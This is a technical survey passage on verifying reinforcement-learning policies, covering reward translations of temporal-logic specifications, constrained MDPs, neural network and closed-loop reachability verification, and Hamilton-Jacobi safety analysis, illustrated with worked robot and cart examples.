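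A correct optimum can still be hard to learn. Hahn and colleagues tested Q-learning on a model with two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a set of states with none, and the second has accepting transitions only at its end. With ζ close to 0, Q-learning assigned the chains equal values, and its policy satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. A trajectory with 20 accepting transitions reaches the terminal state with probability 0.999999 when ζ = 0.5, but only 0.18 when ζ = 0.99. With larger ζ, Q-learning produced a policy that chose the second chain, which is the correct one.

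This construction turns the formula into an undiscounted reachability problem, so Q-learning can still get stuck in the way Bozkurt and colleagues describe. Their remedy is to make the discount factor depend on the state. An accepting state pays 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. Every other state pays nothing and discounts by a larger factor γ. If γ were 1, infinitely many visits to accepting states would add up to

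(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1,

however far apart the visits were. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that the value of each policy tends to its probability of satisfying the formula as γ approaches 1, provided that γ_B approaches 1 more slowly. For example, suppose a policy visits an accepting state every ten steps forever. With a single discount factor of 0.99, its value at an accepting state is about 0.10. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, it is about 0.92.

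In the robot example, the goal has value 1 under the repaired scheme, so "slow" and "fast" have the same values as under the original reward, and "slow" is still better only when γ is above 0.972. The new scheme extends the convergence as γ approaches 1 to formulas about repeated visits, but γ must still exceed an unknown threshold. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) has a similar theorem, in which a suitable discount factor and limit on rewards exist for each product MDP.

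Several later papers set γ to exactly 1 in the non-accepting states, which removes the threshold but also the contraction there. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Bellman equation may then have many solutions. In the robot's case, the equation for "crash" becomes V(crash) = V(crash), which any number satisfies. If a learner converges to V(crash) = 2, going fast appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, more than the true value of 1 for going slow.

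Xuan and colleagues proved that the solution for a fixed policy is correct if the value is 0 in every set of states that has no accepting state and that the induced chain never leaves. These sets depend on the policy. Under "always wait", the state "start" forms such a set by itself, so its value must be 0, but under "always slow" its value is 1. A follow-up, *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024), therefore warns that the condition may fail while an algorithm is updating its policy.

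### Average reward

A finite delay does not change the long-run average reward per step, so this objective does not favor reaching the target sooner. Alur and colleagues use it to translate reachability exactly. The reward is 0 until the trajectory first reaches the target and 1 at every step from then on. A successful trajectory averages 1 and an unsuccessful one 0, so the expected average is the reachability probability. "Always slow" scores 1, "always fast" 0.9 and "always wait" 0. For safety, the reward is 1 at every step until the first violation.

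Repeated reachability is harder because the average reward depends on how often an event occurs. Alur and colleagues proved that no finite reward rule based only on the labels works for "visit b infinitely often" in every MDP. They left open whether a rule that also uses the states and actions could.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that every omega-regular property can be translated into a long-run average reward. The rule that assigns the rewards needs memory. For example, if a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, a single visit does not change the long-run average, so a rule based only on the current transition gives the same average for one visit as for none.

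In the simplest case, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Le and colleagues choose accepting end components with exactly one permitted action in each state. A trajectory that follows these actions almost surely visits every state in the component infinitely often, and so satisfies the property. The rule gives a reward of 1 per step while the policy follows them, and nothing after any deviation. Without the restriction to one action per state, a policy could collect reward forever in a part of the component with no accepting state. When the possible transitions are unknown, the rule records those seen so far and recalculates the components after each discovery, which can require exponentially many memory states.

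For every policy, the average reward under this rule is at most the probability of satisfying the specification, and the two have the same maximum. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum therefore satisfies the specification with a probability within ε of the maximum. Alur and colleagues had shown that no translation of safety or reachability to discounted reward can preserve near-optimality in this way, even if the translation is allowed to modify the MDP.

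The translation is exact, but the guarantee for learning holds only in the limit. In round k, the algorithm of Le and colleagues solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within 1/k, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. For the robot, γ first exceeds 35/36 in round 37. Without q, a learner cannot determine when it has passed the corresponding round. No algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for all such specifications after a number of samples fixed in advance.

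Changing the specification is one way around that limit. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds the discount into the logic, so that late satisfaction counts for less, and outlines an algorithm with a bound on the number of samples it needs. For the robot, however, a discounted version of "eventually reach the goal" can again favour going fast.

Kazemi and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in March 2026, obtained a more practical average-reward method by covering fewer cases. The learner runs continuously and never resets the environment. The MDP must be communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. The specification must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that a sequence that satisfies it still does so after any finite prefix is added. "Eventually reach the goal" qualifies, but "never crash"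 does not. The method also excludes the robot's MDP, which is not communicating because the robot never leaves "goal" or "crash".

Their reward is 1 for each accepting transition, and the learner can also reset the automaton but receives a penalty each time. Without resets, an early commitment in the automaton could be irreversible, and the product might no longer be communicating. The penalty must be large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. If every policy that resets forever does so at least once in 100 steps, a penalty above 100 is enough, but the true minimum frequency is unknown. In their experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies in the continuing setting, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

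| Method | Specifications | Guarantee | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state (Hahn and colleagues) | all omega-regular | reward-optimal policies maximise the satisfaction probability if ζ is large enough | threshold unknown, unless probability 1 is achievable |
| State-dependent discounting (Bozkurt and colleagues) | all LTL | values tend to the satisfaction probabilities as γ approaches 1 | threshold for γ unknown |
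| Average reward with memory (Le and colleagues) | all omega-regular | exact translation, which also preserves near-optimality | exponential size; learning succeeds only in the limit |
| Average reward with resets (Kazemi and colleagues) | absolute liveness, in communicating MDPs | optimal policies satisfy the specification with maximum probability if the penalty is large enough | penalty threshold unknown; learning succeeds only in the limit |

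All four methods aim to maximize the probability of meeting the specification, but even the maximum may be too low, so the engineer has to check the learned policy. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) built *Mungojerrie*, a tool that does this for finite models. It trains a policy under a chosen reward scheme and then model-checks the Markov chain that the policy induces. In one test, they trained policies with two equivalent automata for the same formula. After 2,000 episodes, training with one automaton reliably produced a policy that satisfied the formula with probability 1, while training with the other usually produced one that satisfied it with probability 0.5.

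### Specification first, reward second

Engineers often want a policy that meets a specification and also earns a high reward. Combining both goals into one reward can produce a policy that fails the specification. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that patrols four rooms, with an electrical wire hanging across the shortest route. The robot can take a long detour or try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. A discounted reward for each completed round can favour fixing the wire, because the shorter route earns rewards sooner.

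Their method instead considers only policies that maximise the probability of patrolling forever and looks for the one with the highest discounted reward. The learned policy took the detour. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) uses a similar ordering, with a safety condition first.

Under such an ordering, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1, action b gives 0, and the specification requires infinitely many b's. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that meets the specification can get a total discounted reward as close to 100 as desired by choosing a for long enough before the first b, but it can never get exactly 100, because that would require choosing a forever.

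### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP keeps reward and safety separate in another way. The learner maximises expected reward subject to a limit d on expected total cost:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d.

If a failure costs 1, everything else costs 0, and no trajectory can incur the cost more than once, the total cost is either 0 or 1. Its expected value therefore equals the probability of failure. The robot cannot leave "crash", so it incurs the cost at most once, and limiting its expected cost to 0.05 is equivalent to requiring P≤0.05[F crash].

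With γ = 0.9 for the reward and no discounting of the cost, the best policy goes fast with probability 1/2 on the first step and slow on every later step. It crashes with probability 0.05 and has a value of 0.726. Going fast carries the same crash risk whenever the robot does it but earns the most reward on the first step, so the policy takes all of its permitted risk then. The best memoryless policy, which goes fast with probability 1/6 on each step, has a slightly lower value of 0.7125.

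A fixed crash penalty would not reliably produce either policy. With a penalty below about 1.86, the optimal policy always goes fast and crashes with probability 0.1. With a penalty above that threshold, the optimal policy always goes slow and never crashes. Exactly at the threshold, all mixtures of the two are equally good, so maximizing reward does not favor one with a crash probability of 0.05.

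Many learning algorithms also discount the cost, so the expected cost no longer equals the failure probability. With γ = 0.9, a robot that waits six times and then goes fast has a discounted cost of 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.048. This cost is within a limit of 0.05, but the robot crashes with probability 0.1. A policy that maximises reward under the discounted limit can also exceed the intended limit on crash probability. One such policy goes fast with probability 7/27 at each step and crashes with probability 0.064. The discrepancy disappears as γ approaches 1. *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (2021) proves that, in this limit, the discounted value of a penalty for reaching unsafe states tends to the penalty times the probability of reaching them.

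The equality also fails if a trajectory can incur the cost repeatedly. Suppose each scrape against a wall costs 1, and compare three policies over 1,000 typical runs:

| Policy | Scrapes in 1,000 runs | Expected cost per run | Probability of any scrape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one scrape in each of 50 runs | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 50 scrapes in a single run | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| C | 100 scrapes in a single run | 0.1 | 0.001 |

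The expected number of scrapes is never smaller than the probability of at least one. An undiscounted cost limit of 0.05 is therefore a sound but incomplete way to enforce a failure limit of 0.05, since it rejects policy C. It also treats A and B as equal, although B's rare bad run might wreck the robot while A's single scrapes do little harm. A limit of one scrape per run on average would allow a policy to scrape the wall 1,000 times in one run out of 1,000.

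An engineer can recover a probability by adding memory to the state, as the automaton product does. A flag that records whether a scrape has occurred lets the model assign a penalty of 1 to the first scrape only, so the expected penalty equals the probability of any scrape. To limit the probability of ten or more scrapes, the state needs a counter from 0 to 10, and the penalty of 1 applies when the counter first reaches 10. This counter makes the state space up to 11 times as large.

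## Neural network policies: bounding one decision, then many steps

COOL-MC runs the network once in each reachable state, which is impossible when the policy's inputs are real-valued sensor readings and infinitely many states are reachable. Verifiers for such policies instead calculate which outputs the network can produce for a whole set of inputs at once.

### The one-step problem

Step-wise verification solves the one-step problem, which consists of an input region X, a network f and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The network is safe on X if no x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. For the robot with a laser range sensor, X was a small box around one reading, and Y contained the outputs that give "forward" the highest score.

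A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the main methods. Let x, between −1 and 1, be the sideways offset of an obstacle ahead of a robot. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂,

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot brakes if y is at least 0 and drives forward if y is negative, so Y is the set of negative numbers. Since h₁ + h₂ equals the absolute value of x, y always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the robot always brakes. In a network with thousands of neurons there is no such shortcut.

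### Constraint solving

A constraint solver treats x, h₁, h₂ and y as unknowns. It searches for values that satisfy the network's equations, the limits on x and the unsafe condition y < 0. Each ReLU has two linear cases: inactive, with an input of at most 0 and an output of 0, or active, with an input of at least 0 and an output equal to it. Two neurons have four combinations:

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs covered | y |
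|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1.5 − x, so at least 0.5 |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 1.5 + x, so at least 0.5 |
| active | active | x = 0 | 1.5 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 1.5 |

No combination allows y < 0, so the policy is safe on X. If the constant in the network were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the first row would allow x = 1 with y = −0.2, and the solver would return that input as a counterexample.

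The method is sound and complete, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 60 neurons is more than 10¹⁸. Solvers can rule out many combinations together, but the problem is still NP-hard. The proof, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, translates logic puzzles into networks. In the 3-SAT problem, one has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate this clause, because

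1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. Adding the results for m clauses gives m exactly when every clause holds. (Further neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) If the output m counts as unsafe, the network has an unsafe input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast complete verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

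Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. Its simplest form passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. In the example, h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1], so y lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. This is wider than the true range because it allows h₁ and h₂ both to be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. Landers and Doryab explain that interval bounds do not capture the dependencies between quantities.

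Let R be any over-approximation of the outputs that the network can produce on X. There are three possible results:

- If R and Y have no point in common, the network is safe on X.
- If R lies entirely inside Y, every input in X is unsafe, which proves a violation.
- If R lies partly inside and partly outside Y, the calculation decides nothing.

The range [−0.5, 1.5] is of the third kind. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues define reachability-based verification using only the second result, so the policy violates the property if and only if R lies inside Y. Taken literally, that definition would pass unsafe networks. With the constant 0.8, for example, R is [−1.2, 0.8], which isn't inside the unsafe set, yet the robot drives forward when x = 1. The survey also defines Y as the set of unsafe outputs, but its worked example of a robot facing an obstacle gives the formula for the safe ones.

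Tighter methods keep a record of how each neuron depends on the input. If the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the output is at most

u(z − l)/(u − l),

the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For h₁ this line is (1 + x)/2 and for h₂ it is (1 − x)/2. The two add up to 1 whatever x is, so y is at least 0.5. This proves safety in one pass, without separating any cases.

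When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each one. If it splits X at 0, one of the two neurons is 0 in each half, and even plain intervals give the exact range [0.5, 1.5]. The verifier sets aside the parts it has proved safe and splits the others again. It can split the input region or split on the two cases of a neuron. Splitting on neurons until none is undecided produces the same combinations of cases as in the constraint solver, so branch-and-bound can be complete for ReLU networks, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

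The leading tools now combine both approaches. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, optimises their slopes to tighten them, then uses branch-and-bound. NeuralSAT learns from each failed combination of cases to avoid similar ones, as logic solvers do, and uses over-approximation to recognise failures early.

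Tools in the competition gained 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually didn't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply an unsafe input, which the organisers ran through the network. The rules required no certificate for a verdict of "safe", so a tool that wrongly reported "safe" was penalised only if another tool found a counterexample.

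Marzari and colleagues found that bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties to check on learned policies grew. Many of the tools performed about equally well on ACAS Xu, an older benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

### Finding every unsafe input

A counterexample shows that an unsafe input exists, but a policy with one unsafe input in a billion may need a different remedy from one that is unsafe on half its inputs. Some methods therefore look for all the inputs in X that lead to Y, called the preimage of Y. Engineers can use this set to choose new training data or to build a shield.

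*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proved that counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete if the inputs lie on a finite grid. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, and its hardest members are at least as hard as those of NP. The proof uses the translation from 3-SAT, in which each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the solutions.

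The exact algorithm runs an ordinary verifier twice on each region, first to look for an unsafe input and then for a safe one. If there is no unsafe input, the whole region is safe, and if there is no safe input, it is all unsafe. If the region contains both, the algorithm splits it in half and repeats both searches on each half. For a small network with two inputs on a grid of 10,201 points, it found 8,951 unsafe points, or 87.7%.

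The survey's figures for larger networks come from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares an exact method with three approximate ones on VCAS, a family of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. PREMAP returns only regions it has proved to lie in the preimage. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe rely on sampling and may include some points outside it.

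| Method | Share of the preimage found | Share of the result that is wrong | Pieces in the result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0 | 131 | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0 | 15 | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 s |

ε-ProVe was almost 10,000 times faster than the exact method, but it also left out nearly a tenth of the set. For a shield this omission matters more than the 0.02% error, because the shield would fail to block the missing inputs. A shield needs an over-approximation of the unsafe inputs, and none of the three approximate methods returned one. The property in this test was also not a safety violation. It was that the first of the nine possible pieces of advice had the highest score.

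RF-ProVe draws random points in each candidate box and keeps the box only if all of them have the required output. If less than 99.5% of a box had the required output, the chance that 1,379 random points all had it would be below 0.995¹³⁷⁹, or about 0.001. This 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so with hundreds of candidates the chance of accepting at least one bad box is higher.

The methods' results differ more on larger policies. In Dubins rejoin, an aircraft-control task, the target was to find 90% of the preimage. PREMAP found 78.7% in 656 seconds, and ε-ProVe found 85% before running into memory problems. RF-ProVe found 90.1% in 66 seconds. The exact method could not handle networks of this size.

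### Feeding the sets back through the environment

To cover many steps, a verifier alternates between the network and the environment. Let the next state be g(x, u), where x is the present state and u is the network's action. Starting from a set R₀ of initial states, the verifier repeats two calculations:

1. Compute a set U_t that contains every action the network can choose in R_t.
2. Compute a set R_{t+1} that contains g(x, u) for every x in R_t and every u in U_t.

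If none of the sets up to R_k intersects the unsafe set, no trajectory from R₀ can enter it within k steps. A bounded disturbance, such as wind, adds one more set to the second calculation. Because the policy is fixed, this analysis is easier than finding the best control against the worst disturbance. It assumes that the network has no memory, since a recurrent network's memory would have to be part of the state.

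Over-approximations can grow quickly in such a loop, even when every single calculation looks harmless. Suppose a cart's position x changes according to

x′ = x + 0.5u,

and the policy is u = −x, which steers towards 0. The real position then halves at every step. From [−1, 1], the network's actions lie in [−1, 1], and this bound is exact. But the interval calculation for the next position adds the two ranges as if they were unrelated:

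[−1, 1] + 0.5 × [−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5].

The result includes a cart at 1 that steers further right, which this policy never does. Each step repeats the error and multiplies the interval by 1.5:

| Step | Plain intervals | True set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±1.5 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | ±2.25 | ±0.25 |
| 3 | ±3.38 | ±0.125 |
| 4 | ±5.06 | ±0.063 |
| 5 | ±7.59 | ±0.031 |

If the cart must stay within ±2, plain intervals already fail to prove that it does at step 2, although the cart never comes near the limit.

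### Keeping the sets tight

One remedy is to bound the action by a formula in x instead of a fixed range. A ReLU network can represent this policy as u = h₂ − h₁, with the same two neurons as in the braking example. Besides the upper line, each ReLU has a lower one: ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. If x lies in [−r, r], the two lines give

u ≤ (r − x)/2 − αx.

Substituting this into x + 0.5u, and doing the same for the lower limit, shows that the next position lies within ±(1 − 0.5α)r. The interval never shrinks with α = 0, shrinks to ±0.24 after five steps with α = 0.5, and is exact with α = 1. The choice of slope therefore decides whether the proof succeeds, which is why α,β-CROWN spends computing time adjusting the slopes.

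Here too, splitting [−1, 1] into halves reduces the first interval from ±1.5 to ±1, and splitting it into 20 pieces reduces it to ±0.55. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables, since 20 pieces for each of four variables make 160,000 boxes.

A third remedy is to use shapes that record dependencies, such as zonotopes, which represent every quantity in terms of shared unknowns. If x = e, with e between −1 and 1, then u = −e and x′ = e − 0.5e = 0.5e, which is exact. Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models do the same for curved sets, which nonlinear equations of motion usually produce.

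A tight set can also prove safety for an unlimited time. After one step the cart's set is ±0.5, which lies inside the initial set ±1. Every later step therefore starts from within the initial set, so the cart never leaves ±1. Plain intervals cannot prove this because they only grow. Certificates systematically use the same kind of one-step condition.

### What closed-loop tools can prove in 2026

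A yearly competition for neural network controllers has existed since 2019, although the survey states that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table gives proof times on some of these benchmarks for the three tools that used the standard setup, in which the controller updates its action at fixed intervals.

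| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller, 1 s | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training, 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, set-based training, 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |

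CORA uses polynomial zonotopes and proved the quadrotor property about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which had to split the initial set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove it only for initial positions and speeds within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4. The tools ranked differently on the double pendulum, so no single kind of set is best for every problem.

The navigation results suggest that training can matter as much as the verifier. Both controllers have the same architecture, but the second learned from sets of states instead of single states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the first and about two seconds for the second.

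No tool has solved the original docking task, which uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In CORA's analysis, the simulated trajectories look stable, but the computed reachable set grows very rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety limit, which makes the permitted speed depend on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach produced a proof after the range of initial speeds was halved. The original cart-pole task is also unsolved. CORA verified it for an initial set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original volume.

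Some of the proofs hold only for a simplified environment. VerticalCAS is a closed-loop version of the aircraft task, in which five of the nine possible advisories let the pilot choose among three accelerations. The specification covers all three, but the tools fixed a rule for choosing among them. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and found a near-collision if the pilot always picks the worst. At 19.5 feet per second they proved safety under both rules, but those proofs don't cover a pilot who mixes the choices.

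Whether a controller meets its specification can also depend on how often it updates its action. Three of the tools proved that the controller for a single pendulum meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous updates, and under this assumption the same controller violates the specification.

The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, though JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several tasks. The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers can handle larger networks when they analyse a single decision, but repeated interaction with the environment makes even these small ones hard to verify.

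### From sets to a finite MDP

Reachable sets show whether a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. To bound the probability, a verifier can turn the sets into the states of a finite MDP and apply the recursion for reachability. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) does this for policies whose actions sometimes go wrong. In its tests, each action had a 0.2 probability of being executed twice by mistake.

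The states of their MDP are boxes. The network may choose different actions in different places within a box, so the program splits the box until the bounds show that each part has only one action. For each part, interval arithmetic gives a box that contains all possible next states. The MDP treats the parts as a nondeterministic choice, because the box alone doesn't determine which part the real state is in. A box counts as failed if it contains any failure state. The maximum probability of failure in this MDP is therefore an upper bound on the probability of failure from every real state in the initial box.

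This construction uses an ordinary MDP with exact probabilities, which come from the fault model. It isn't enough for stochastic policies, where the network outputs a probability for each action and these probabilities vary within a box. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used interval MDPs, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. They find these ranges by computing the lowest and highest score the network can give each action across the box. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and all other scores are at their minimum. For example, if one action scores between 1 and 2 and the only other action scores between 0 and 1, softmax gives the first a probability between 0.5 and 0.88.

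Let x_k(b) be the upper bound on the probability of failing within k steps from box b. It is 1 if b contains a failure state. Otherwise it is 0 for k = 0, and for larger k

x_k(b) = max_j max_p Σ_b′ p(b′) · x_{k−1}(b′),

where j ranges over the parts of b, and p over all probability distributions that respect the ranges for part j. Suppose a box has a single part, from which the process fails with probability between 0.02 and 0.05 and otherwise returns to the same box. Then x₁ = 0.05 and x₂ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. There is no question of when to stop the iteration, because the number of steps is fixed.

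Induction on k shows that the bound also holds for the original system. For k = 0, it holds because a box with any failure state has the value 1. Suppose it holds for k − 1, and take a real state s in some part j of a box b that hasn't failed. Each action leads from s to a real state inside the box that the abstraction assigns to that action. By assumption, the value of that box is at least the real state's probability of failing in the remaining k − 1 steps. Averaging these values using the policy's real action probabilities at s therefore gives at least the true probability of failure from s. Those action probabilities lie within the ranges, so they are among the distributions p in the maximum, and x_k(b) is at least this average.

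Bacci and Parker's published proof sets every transition probability to its upper limit, and these limits can add up to more than 1. Using the actual probabilities avoids the problem and leaves the theorem unchanged.

Choosing the lowest probabilities in the ranges doesn't give a lower bound. In the example, this choice gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396 for two steps. But the failed box may consist mostly of safe states, and if the real trajectories enter only those, the true probability is 0.

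The usefulness of the upper bound depends on how finely the program divides the states. For one cruise-control policy and a horizon of seven steps, Bacci and Parker obtained very different bounds. The spread in the table is the widest range of probabilities allowed for any action in a part of the state space. "Reuse" means the program saves time by replacing a new box with an older one that contains it.

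| Shape of the sets | Spread | Reuse | Bound on the crash probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 min |

All five bounds are correct, so the true probability is at most 0.031, and the first bound was at least twenty times the true value. An engineer with a limit of 0.05 could not have told from the first three runs whether the system met it. In a bouncing-ball test, rectangles with reuse gave a bound of 0.63 over 20 steps, while octagons proved that failure was impossible.

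These horizons are short. With a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker could typically get no further than 20 steps for the ball, 7 for the cruise control and 6 for a pendulum. Building the abstraction took most of the time, and solving the finished interval MDP took little.

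## Worst-case reachability in continuous control

Set propagation tests one finished controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard method in control theory, instead finds the states from which some controller could keep the system safe even if the wind, the road surface or another vehicle behaves as badly as possible. This is the best-policy problem from model checking, except that an opponent, rather than chance, determines the disturbances.

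### Margins and safe sets

The engineer first chooses a margin h(s), a number that is negative in failure states and at least 0 elsewhere, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value V(s) is the lowest margin on the trajectory from s, under the best control and the worst disturbance. The safe set contains the states with V(s) ≥ 0. (Some papers reverse the signs.)

Suppose a car is 11 metres from a wall, so h = 11, and approaches it at 10 metres per second. If the car can always brake at 5 metres per second squared, it stops after 10 metres, so V = 1. If a wet road may weaken the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car may need 12.5 metres to stop, so V = −1.5. The car is then outside the safe set, although its present margin is still 11.

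V satisfies a one-step recursion. The lowest margin on a trajectory is either the present margin or the lowest margin from the next state s′ onwards, whichever is smaller. The present margin does not depend on the next action, so only the second term needs maximising:

V(s) = min{h(s), max_a V(s′)}.

With a disturbance d, the second term becomes max_a min_d V(s′). The disturbance can respond to the chosen action but cannot foresee later ones.

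For a system without randomness or disturbances, the recursion for the minimal crash probability follows from this one. Let x(s) be 1 if V(s) is negative and 0 otherwise. Then x(s) is 1 in failure states and min_a x(s′) elsewhere, which is the earlier equation with every transition probability equal to 0 or 1.

In continuous time, with equations of motion f and a final time T, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation:

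min{h(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max_a min_d ∇V · f(s, a, d)} = 0, with V(s, T) = h(s).

At each point, the value V either equals the present margin or stays constant along the best trajectory. V often has kinks where the best action changes, so the theory uses viscosity solutions, a generalised notion of solution that allows kinks.

### The cost of a grid

The classical method stores V at the points of a grid, starts from V = h and applies the recursion repeatedly. After k iterations, the value stored at each point is the lowest margin over the next k time steps. These values never increase from one iteration to the next, and their limit is the greatest fixed point.

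Grids also suffer from state explosion. With 100 values per variable, a grid over the car's distance and speed has 10,000 points, but a grid over six variables has 10¹², which take up eight terabytes at eight bytes per point. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at about six variables.

Even a completed grid computation is not automatically a proof, because the solver interpolates between grid points and usually ignores the resulting error. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds* (2025) addresses this by computing two value functions on the grid, one guaranteed to lie above the true value and one below it, much as interval iteration does for a finite MDP.

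Reinforcement learning can replace the grid with a neural network trained on sampled transitions, but the network does not start from V = h. Any constant below every margin is a false fixed point of the recursion, so a network that starts too low could stay there. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) note in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that the undiscounted operator is not a contraction and that discounting can make it one.

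### How discounting makes doomed states look safe

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the discounted version that most later work builds on:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), max_a V(s′)}.

It describes a process that stops at each step with probability 1 − γ and is then scored by its current margin. As with discounted reward, the factor γ makes the operator a contraction with a single fixed point.

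That fixed point can have the wrong sign. Suppose failure is unavoidable in n steps, with margin 1 at every step before it and −0.5 from then on. The true value is −0.5 throughout. In the discounted version the failure state also has value −0.5, and each earlier state satisfies Vₙ = (1 − γ) + γVₙ₋₁, so

Vₙ = 1 − 1.5γⁿ.

This is positive once γⁿ falls below 2/3. With γ = 0.9, a doomed state looks safe when n is at least 4, and with γ = 0.99, when n is at least 41. A controller that makes ten decisions a second therefore gets less than half a second of warning with γ = 0.9 and about four seconds with γ = 0.99.

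The term (1 − γ)h(s) replaces part of a minimum with a number at least as large, so the discounted value is never below the true one. The method therefore never classifies a safe state as unsafe, but it does classify some unsafe states as safe, which makes it unsound even when the solution is exact. Raising the safety threshold above 0 does not solve the problem, because the value of a doomed state approaches 1 as n grows, and 1 is also the value of a state whose margin stays at 1 forever. Making the margin in failure states more negative only increases the n at which the error first appears. With a margin of −5 instead of −0.5 and γ = 0.9, the doomed state is classified as safe from n = 18 onward.

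For reach-avoid problems, discounting errs on the side of safety. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) proves that its discounted method is sound, meaning that it never includes a state from which the system cannot reach the target safely. Discounting acts like a chance of stopping at each step, and it lowers the value because a process that stops early has usually not reached the target. If the target margin is −1 on the way and 0.5 on arrival, the value n steps away is −1 + 1.5γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this value is negative from four steps onward, so the method is incomplete because it wrongly rejects those states.

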